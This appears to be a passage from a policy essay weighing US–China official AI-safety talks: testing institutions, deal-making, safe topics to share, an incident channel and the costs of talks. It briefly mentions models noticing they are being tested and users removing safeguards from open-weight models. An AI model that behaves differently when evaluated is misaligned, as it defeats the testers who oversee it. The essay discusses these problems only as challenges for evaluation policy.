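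R Street, a Washington think tank, objects in *AI Dialogue with China* that the Treasury "has no business establishing technical norms around AI safety". That's a good reason to keep Treasury Secretary Bessent from negotiating a benchmark, but not to keep him out of the talks. He can get a meeting with a Chinese vice-premier, which CAISI's director probably can't. Once Bessent and the vice-premier have agreed that the two countries' testers may talk, they can leave the technical discussions to the testers.

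China has a similar problem. Before the talks began, there were rumours that it might send Cai Qi, a member of the Communist Party's top leadership body. The analyst Paul Triolo, whom MacCarthy and Schonander quote, said that such authority is useful only if each delegation also includes experts on hacking, intelligence and how AI laboratories work. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first dialogue took place within the regular trade consultations. Trade negotiators have plenty of authority, but there is no public evidence that either side brought anyone who tests models.

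American testers would also struggle to find their counterparts, because CAISI combines several jobs that China divides among institutions. CAISI tests models, has agreements with the leading developers, and represents the government in the International Network. In China, CAICT runs regular tests for companies that register, the Shanghai laboratory studies extreme risks, and CnAISDA handles foreign contacts. A plausible reason is that China already had several capable institutions when other countries began founding AI safety institutes, and found it easier to connect them than to put one in charge.

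If CAISI dealt only with CnAISDA, the body responsible for receiving it, it would hear about testing second-hand. The Shanghai laboratory could discuss its methods directly, but couldn't say what the security ministries think of the results. CAISI can't speak for the whole American government either, since it doesn't control the classified cyber benchmark that came out of the June 2026 executive order. A useful delegation on either side would have to include several institutions, which would make it slower to assemble and more likely to disagree internally.

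Much of the expertise in the United States is in companies. Singer wants the government to work closely with them, partly because they know their own models best and partly because they can warn officials before a discussion reveals trade secrets. He adds that the government should keep in mind that companies have their own interests. For example, a developer might be more willing to help describe tests that its own model passes.

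### Should the talks try to reach a deal?

MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for the Brookings Institution, want technical experts in government agencies to be in regular contact, without bargaining for concessions. Each side would explain how it tests for and reduces a short list of dangers: hacking, help with weapons of mass destruction, and failures such as defective code that could damage critical infrastructure.

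The word "parallel" in this sense comes from Matt Sheehan of Carnegie. If China tests models for biological risks because it doesn't want a biological attack in Shanghai, it has a reason to continue even when relations with Washington collapse. A promise to test in return for chips would last only as long as the chips kept coming. This is a good argument for keeping the exchange separate from trade, so it is worrying that the September dialogue was part of the trade consultations. The same two officials negotiate both, and one of them could easily cancel a meeting of testers over a tariff.

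MacCarthy and Schonander are less clear about where an exchange should lead. They say it might eventually cover red lines and restrictions on release, once the two sides trust each other more, but they also write that the parties shouldn't aim for a treaty "or even shared norms". Two governments would seem to need something like a shared norm to agree on when a test result is dangerous. Their version of the exchange would spread testing skills but leave most of the calibration problem unsolved.

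Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official whom they quote, wants the goals to include agreements that "place some constraints on China's development of AI", in return for "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities". A clear argument for such agreements is that sharing methods doesn't oblige anyone to act on the results. A Chinese laboratory could learn from CAISI how to test well, find that its model can help someone make a pathogen, and publish the weights anyway. McGuire also supports tighter chip controls and thinks they wouldn't prevent cooperation on safety. China may disagree, since *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips among the big disputes the leaders left unresolved.

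R Street takes the opposite view, that the United States should talk but not sign anything. It cites two treaties. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size of the great powers' battleship fleets until Japan renounced it in 1934, after the other members had spent years planning their navies around the limits. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history. Inspectors could measure a battleship, but AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage, so cheating on an AI agreement would be even harder to detect.

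McGuire and R Street are both suspicious of China and differ mainly on whether anyone could enforce a limit. R Street's doubts are more convincing for now, because evaluators have no agreed unit for dangerous capability and no test can reveal a model that a government keeps hidden. But this objection applies to a binding agreement, and R Street itself welcomes dialogue. It worries that if the two governments exchange testing methods, officials who need something to announce at a summit will turn a shared measurement into a limit. They might, but better measurement would also make it easier to tell whether a proposed limit could work.

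Other suggestions fall between a technical exchange and a treaty. Triolo imagines a crisis mechanism with red lines on AI-enabled hacking, biological risks, military escalation and stolen models. Some analysts favour a commitment to reduce malicious AI activity, similar to the 2015 US–China agreement on cyber theft, according to Republic World's *Trump–Xi Summit Puts AI Rivalry in Spotlight Amid Mythos Model Shockwaves*. Exchanging test methods could help with either, because a government can't easily enforce a red line on biological risk if it doesn't know how to test for that risk.

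Singer would start with testing. He compares it to crash tests for cars, except that a model can change after its release. He doesn't think the failure in Geneva shows much about how an exchange would go today, because Chinese institutions were doing less work on extreme risks then. He also rejects any deal in which the United States relaxes chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments.

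The former officials whom Chow interviewed in July 2026 support talks because of the insight they give into China's progress and weaknesses. Gaining that insight means asking many questions and answering few, which only works if the Chinese delegation is less careful. If both delegations take this approach, neither will learn anything.

Chinese scholars tend to emphasise equality. Cai Cuihong of Fudan wants a mutual exchange on evaluation methods rather than American training for China. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, who has taken part in unofficial talks, said that China probably hopes the United States will distinguish "between AI governance and technological containment". Hass and Chan write in *Can the US and China cooperate on AI* that Xi's larger aim is for China to help lead global AI governance, including technical standards, and that being seen to work with the Americans would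 help.

China wants to shape testing standards, which gives it a reason to hold meetings even if it learns nothing from them. It also has a reason to bring good work, because it has to show that it can test. American officials could take advantage of this by asking the Chinese testers to present first.

### What can rivals safely share?

Bucknall and colleagues compare technical areas of AI safety in which rivals might cooperate. They warn that working together can make AI systems more capable of harm, reveal sensitive information, or give one partner a chance to sabotage the other. They conclude that shared protocols and research on verification, meaning ways to check what another party is doing with AI, may be suitable areas for cooperation.

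Protocols are relatively safe to share because they only describe how to do something. If CAISI explained how many people it puts on a red team and when it lets them stop, a Chinese laboratory couldn't use that information to hack anyone, and there would be no code in which to hide a backdoor. Shared testing software is riskier, and questions about biological weapons are riskier still.

Singer sets roughly the same limit, and would also withhold specialist knowledge in fields such as biology. MacCarthy and Schonander want the talks to cover the security of open-weight models, because no one has worked out how to stop users from removing a model's safeguards after downloading it. They warn the United States not to use this issue to press China to stop releasing models openly, and note that American policy also encourages open models.

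Access to the best American models would be off the agenda. The US government has lifted its export controls on Fable 5, but it still restricts Mythos 5 to approved American users. Triolo calls Chinese access to such models "politically radioactive" in Washington.

Such a narrow agenda makes an exchange harder to defend, because most topics that are safe to discuss with Beijing are also safe to publish. CAISI could publish a guide to organising red teams for testers anywhere to use, so an official meeting has to offer something beyond what the guide would contain.

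### What officials can add

In July 2025 CAICT rated two Chinese models as high risk, out of the 15 it had tested. The ratings are public, but they don't show what happened next. Perhaps the developers fixed the models, a regulator delayed a release, or nobody did anything. A Chinese scholar at an unofficial meeting could make an informed guess, but a Chinese official with the right responsibilities could give the government's answer, and the Americans could ask about it again at the next meeting. Even a refusal to answer would be slightly informative.

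Officials can also confirm which risks their government takes seriously. Several Chinese documents mention loss of control over AI, but foreigners can't easily tell whether a sentence reflects a government priority or only the drafter's own interest. PTI's *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026) reported that China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said after the September summit that the leaders had agreed to jointly prevent misuse of AI. Wang was speaking for the government, but ministers usually speak in generalities. "Misuse" could mean a terrorist using AI to develop a pathogen or a student using it to draw a rude cartoon of a politician. A tester could ask which of these China's tests cover, with someone of Wang's authority present to confirm that the answer was official.

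Follow-up questions are a weaker argument for official contact, because researchers also answer questions by email. An evaluator in Shanghai who wants to know what CAISI's AutoNudge feature does would start by writing to ask. Officials are needed when the person who knows the answer needs permission to give it, as CAISI's staff probably would before answering a Chinese institution.

The incident channel is the best example of something that only governments can set up, though so far it's mostly an idea. Bessent wants each government to be able to warn the other quickly when one of its own models causes serious trouble, but nobody has said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The two governments also need to decide what counts as serious, because staff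 will learn to ignore alerts if the threshold is too low, and alerts will arrive after the press has reported the incident if it's too high.

China can warn the United States about a Chinese model only if it knows what the model is doing. That is harder with open-weight models, because anybody can run a downloaded copy without telling the developer. A bank in Ohio might notice an attack by a Chinese model before anyone in China did, so the channel should let each side report on the other's models too.

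Suppose CAISI found that a new Chinese model could break into a common type of power-station controller. A public announcement would alert attackers as well as power companies. CAISI could contact the developer privately, but if hackers were already using the model and Washington suspected the Chinese state, it would need to reach a Chinese official. The official would immediately ask a Chinese laboratory whether the American result was right. If the laboratory already knew how CAISI ran that kind of test, it could probably repeat it in a few hours. Otherwise, it might spend days working out whether the Americans had made a mistake or were making an accusation. This may be the best practical reason to exchange testing methods before an emergency, though it depends on Chinese officials answering when contacted. American officials have complained that China often doesn't answer the existing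 military hotline, according to Republic World.

### Unofficial meetings as an alternative

Many of the same subjects come up at unofficial meetings. Ruwitch (2026), in *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI*, describes an informal network of dialogues at think tanks and universities, where American and Chinese experts discuss the dangers of AI and what to do about them. Singer, who runs some of these dialogues, still thinks official talks are worth having.

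People at an unofficial meeting can speculate, disagree with their own government and propose ideas without committing anyone to them. They can often keep meeting when officials can't. The Stanford workshops with Chinese nuclear scientists, for example, continued after the laboratory exchanges of the 1990s collapsed. Unofficial work also doesn't require CAISI to have a Chinese counterpart, because an American university and the Shanghai laboratory could test the same open-weight model and compare transcripts.

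They could probably learn most of the practical lessons that the allied institutes learned in 2024. If that's the main purpose, an unofficial exercise would be quicker to arrange and less likely to be drawn into a dispute over tariffs. An official exchange is better when government testers know things that even well-connected academics don't, as CAISI's staff do about their own tests, or when the discussion concerns thresholds that a government hasn't published.

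Unofficial meetings also depend on official attitudes. Before the Beijing summit, Republic World quoted a source who complained that it had become "increasingly difficult" to get senior Western figures to engage directly with China on AI, but said a positive signal from the leaders could change this. Researchers who work with government, or hope to, may avoid Chinese colleagues if they think the contact will look bad later. An official dialogue could therefore help by making unofficial meetings respectable, even if it never discussed a single test.

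### What talks cost

The people who could explain CAISI's methods to Chinese visitors also have to test the next Chinese model. Between mid-July and mid-September 2026, they produced assessments of GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. Preparing to meet a rival takes longer than preparing to meet an ally because lawyers and security officials have to review every slide. If preparing for and attending a two-day meeting takes four testers three weeks each, CAISI loses about 60 working days. That could be a good use of their time if CAISI learns a better method of testing agents, but a poor one if the meeting is a general discussion of risks and benefits.

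Testers can also give away more than they intend, because their questions show what they don't know. An American who asks how to stop a model from noticing that it's being tested has told the Chinese that CAISI hasn't solved this problem. That gives away little, since researchers everywhere complain about it. A question about a specific kind of industrial controller could give away something more sensitive. Officials can reduce the risk by agreeing on the questions beforehand, but they would then lose some of the spontaneity that makes a meeting more useful than a letter.

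False reassurance is a more subtle risk. If the Shanghai laboratory gave an impressive presentation on biological testing, the Americans might go home and report that China takes the risk seriously, which may be true of everyone they met. But the laboratory may not test most Chinese models before release, and may have no power to delay one. Chinese visitors could make the same mistake about the United States. CAISI's methods are good, and visitors who saw only those might assume that it can block a release, which it can't.

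Sheehan is right that a conversation can show whether the other side has thought hard about a danger, but it is much weaker evidence of whether the other side will act. The problem is worse at summits, because both governments want to announce a success. Trump and Xi can agree that humans should control military AI without either explaining which weapons they mean, and the public may reasonably assume that somebody has checked.

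Testers can guard against this by asking their counterparts what they have done as well as how they test: which models they tested last year, how long before release, and what changed because of the results. Suppose a Chinese official says that the laboratory tested nine of the twelve most capable new models, and that one developer delayed its release by a month. The Americans could check part of that against public release dates. If the official can describe the tests in detail but can't name a model that anyone delayed or withheld, the Americans should be less reassured.
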